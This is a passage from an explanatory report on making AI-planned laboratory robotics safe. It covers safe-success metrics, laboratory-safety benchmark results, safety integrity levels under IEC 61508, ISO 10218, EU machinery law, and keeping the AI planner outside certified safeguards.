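|---|---|---|
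| Success | Runs that reach the goal | 80% |
| Violation | Runs that break a safety condition | 35% |
| Safe success | Runs that reach the goal and break nothing | 50% |
| Unsafe success | Runs that reach the goal but break something | 30% |

*SafeStage* uses safe success as its main measure, which can differ greatly from plain success. In one group of robot policies that *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested on simulated kitchen tasks, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the safety score stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Nearly half of the successful runs were unsafe, for weak and strong policies alike. The policy with the most successes ranked sixth of nine for safety. A laboratory that chose its policy by success rate would complete more tasks, but also complete more of them unsafely.

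Safeguards can stop useful work, so a laboratory should also count how often the safeguards intervene and how many successes are lost as a result, as Yang and colleagues did for LabGuard. They ran each test with only three random seeds and warn that results vary a lot on long tasks.

A laboratory should record at least these rates:

- the share of planted dangerous plans that each check misses, and the share that all of them miss
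- the share of good plans that the checks refuse
- the share of finished runs that broke a limit
- the share of attempted recoveries that failed or left a wrong record
- the time from a fault to a safe state

False alarms add up across checks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are dangerous and each of three checks wrongly refuses 5% of the safe ones. If these errors are independent, the checks together refuse about 14% of the 950 safe plans, or 135. They also stop about 49 of the 50 dangerous plans, so nearly three out of four refusals are false alarms. If this leads people to override the checks, the miss rate in use will be higher than in testing.

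### What current benchmarks find

Three recent benchmarks focus on laboratory safety. *LabSafety Bench* uses written questions. GPT-4o answered 86.55% of its text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but none of the 19 models tested scored above 70% when they had to identify the hazards in a described situation themselves. Even these lower scores may be too high, because longer answers can score higher by mentioning more hazards. The newest models tested, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, date from early 2025.

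In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) moved closer to real equipment by recording 164 tasks with a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The models saw the images, answered multiple-choice questions, and then had to find the hazards and write a safe plan in their own words. For the more dangerous tasks, the right answer was to stop and warn someone, or to refuse. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

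| | Multiple choice | Safety score | High risks judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 77.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 70.0 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest safety score, but it underestimated about a third of the high risks, more than GPT-4o did. The safety score doesn't show this because it averages ten measures, some of which are higher for feasible plans. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied on multiple choice but differed by almost ten points in safety score, so multiple-choice results poorly predict performance on the harder task.

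Sun and colleagues also found that the models gave too little attention to transparent glassware, which most chemistry experiments use. In the same study, a language model acting as judge gave GPT-4o's plans 78.4 out of 100, but only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. The human participants' plans scored 88.4, and 85.4% of them matched. An auditor should therefore be cautious about safety scores that come only from a language model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro date from late 2025, and newer planners may do better.

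*SafeLab*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests motions instead of answers. It has 64 simulated tasks, including pouring liquids, operating instruments and moving glassware with two arms. For the five robot policies tested, the rate of completing tasks safely was more than 30 percentage points below the rate of completing them at all in each of the three areas. Training a small correction on top of an existing policy raised the safe completion rate by 33 to 43 percentage points in simulation.

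*SafeLab* also replayed 50 motions on real equipment, and the safety outcome matched the simulation in 43 of them (86%). That is good enough for comparing policies. For a safety case, it matters less how many mismatches there were than whether those motions were safe in simulation but unsafe in reality. If 25 of the 50 motions were safe in simulation and all 7 mismatches were among them, 28% of those 25 motions would have been unsafe in reality.

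These benchmark scores can help a laboratory choose between planners, but the failure rate of its equipment has to come from its own records. A failure rate depends on how often hazards arise, and the people who write a benchmark choose that frequency themselves. A planner that recognises 90% of hazards will miss one in 1% of runs if one run in ten contains a hazard, but in only 0.01% if one run in a thousand does. The scores also leave out equipment faults and the other safeguards, which may stop a bad plan.

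### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in other industries already have a method for deciding how reliable a safeguard must be. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to chemical plants and similar processes. Under both standards, engineers assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to each safety function, such as "cut the power if the hotplate exceeds 65 °C".

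| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required level depends on how often the function has to act. Suppose the planner writes ten plans a year that would overheat the hotplate and start a fire, and the laboratory accepts at most one such fire in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year. The earlier checks stop most of these plans, and the cut-out has to stop the rest.

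If the three checks were independent, 0.1% of the plans would get through, or 0.01 a year. The cut-out could then fail 5% of the times it is needed, which is SIL 1. With the shared map error, 0.21 plans a year get through, so the cut-out may fail only 0.24% of the times it is needed, which is SIL 2. IEC 61511 allows a claim of at most a tenfold risk reduction for an ordinary control system. If the auditor treats the three checks as one such system, the cut-out has to handle one plan a year and may fail only 0.05% of the times it is needed, which is SIL 3.

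How often people test the cut-out also affects its safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose its contact sticks once in 100 years on average. With a test every year, a stuck contact goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the cut-out fails when needed is about 0.5%. With a test every ten years, the chance is about 5%, and the cut-out drops from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1.

A second cut-out, like a second check on a plan, helps less when both can fail from the same cause. If two cut-outs each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures have a cause that affects both, such as heat that welds their contacts, the figure is about 0.1%. Under IEC 61508, engineers estimate the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, called the beta factor.

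Besides a low calculated failure rate, the standard requires engineers to follow rules when they specify, design, test and change a safety function. These rules are needed because a design error is present in every copy of a device from the first day, and nobody can predict it from wear.

### Rules for robots and machines

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its two parts cover the robot itself and the complete installation, including the gripper and the objects it handles. The 2025 revision, which replaced the 2011 edition, states more explicitly what the safety functions must achieve, incorporates guidance on people and robots sharing a space, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

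The standard calls for a risk assessment of a known application, but an AI planner may find a new use for the robot every day. A laboratory can handle this by assessing the risks of working within fixed limits: a maximum speed, a permitted space, and lists of approved tools and materials. The planner can then choose freely within those limits, and any plan that goes outside them needs a new assessment.

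Machinery in the European Union also has to meet legal requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. There is no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG.

The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A test rig built for one project may qualify, but a commercial liquid-handling robot or a permanent robot cell probably does not. An organisation that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a university may have the same duties as a company.

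Several of the requirements match problems from the earlier stages:

- A fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not create a hazard.
- A lost network connection must not create one either, and a machine must not drop what it is holding.
- An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it only backs up other safeguards.
- A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns must stay within its defined task and movement space.
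- Neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard.

When such learning machines use software-based safety systems, manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on safety decisions and keep the data for a year.

Some products need an assessment by an independent body. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Gowling WLG concludes that any machinery using machine learning for a safety function will need certification. The quoted wording seems narrower, since a neural network that no longer changes after training may not count as self-evolving. Manufacturers should get legal advice before relying on this narrower reading.

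The EU has also removed machinery from the directly applicable rules for high-risk AI in the AI Act, its general law on AI, through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the machinery rules.

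Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety components without equivalent binding rules for two years, such as rules on training data quality. The general machinery requirements still apply, so a component that fails to detect a person would not be lawful just because it uses AI. But an inspector will have fewer specific duties to check it against.

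### Whether the planner belongs in the certified part

This kind of engineering is hard to apply to an AI planner. A certified function has a complete specification, such as "power off above 65 °C", and engineers can trace each line of its code to a requirement. Nobody can write a complete specification for a language model that plans experiments. The same request can produce different plans on different days, and a supplier may replace the model without notice. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI even to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

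Testing can't make up for the missing specification. SIL 2 allows a function in frequent use at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Under the 3/n rule, supporting that claim takes 3 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years. A hundred identical laboratories could do this in under four years, but several new versions of the model would probably have come out by then.

Engineers usually keep the planner outside the certified part, as in the Simplex design. They then certify only small functions, such as the cut-out, the door's light beam and the pump's maximum dose, and can change the planner as often as they like. This also simplifies the legal position, because a planner that performs no safety function is not a safety component.

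There are good arguments against relying on this separation alone. Simple functions respond only to what they measure, so a temperature cut-out cannot detect that the planner has chosen two chemicals that release chlorine when mixed. Fixed limits also block legitimate work. A 65 °C cut-out prevents every experiment at 80 °C, and people who need to run one may bypass it. Some hazards, such as a person lying partly hidden on the floor, may be impossible to detect without machine learning. Engineers have to certify such a detector before it can count as a safeguard, but a detector with one narrow task is much easier to certify than a planner.

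Where an error could injure someone, it seems best to keep the planner outside the certified part of the system and to claim no risk reduction for the planner's own safety checks. If an error could only ruin a sample, a laboratory can rely on uncertified checks and accept some losses. For hazards that no simple device can detect, such as incompatible chemicals, the laboratory can limit which chemicals the robot can reach and have a person load them.

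The planner still belongs in the safety case, because its mistakes determine how often the certified functions have to act. If a new version wrote 100 dangerous heating plans a year instead of ten, and the same 2.1% got past the checks, the cut-out would have to stop about two a year instead of 0.21. It would then count as a function in frequent use, and the auditor would have to redo the calculation in failures per hour.
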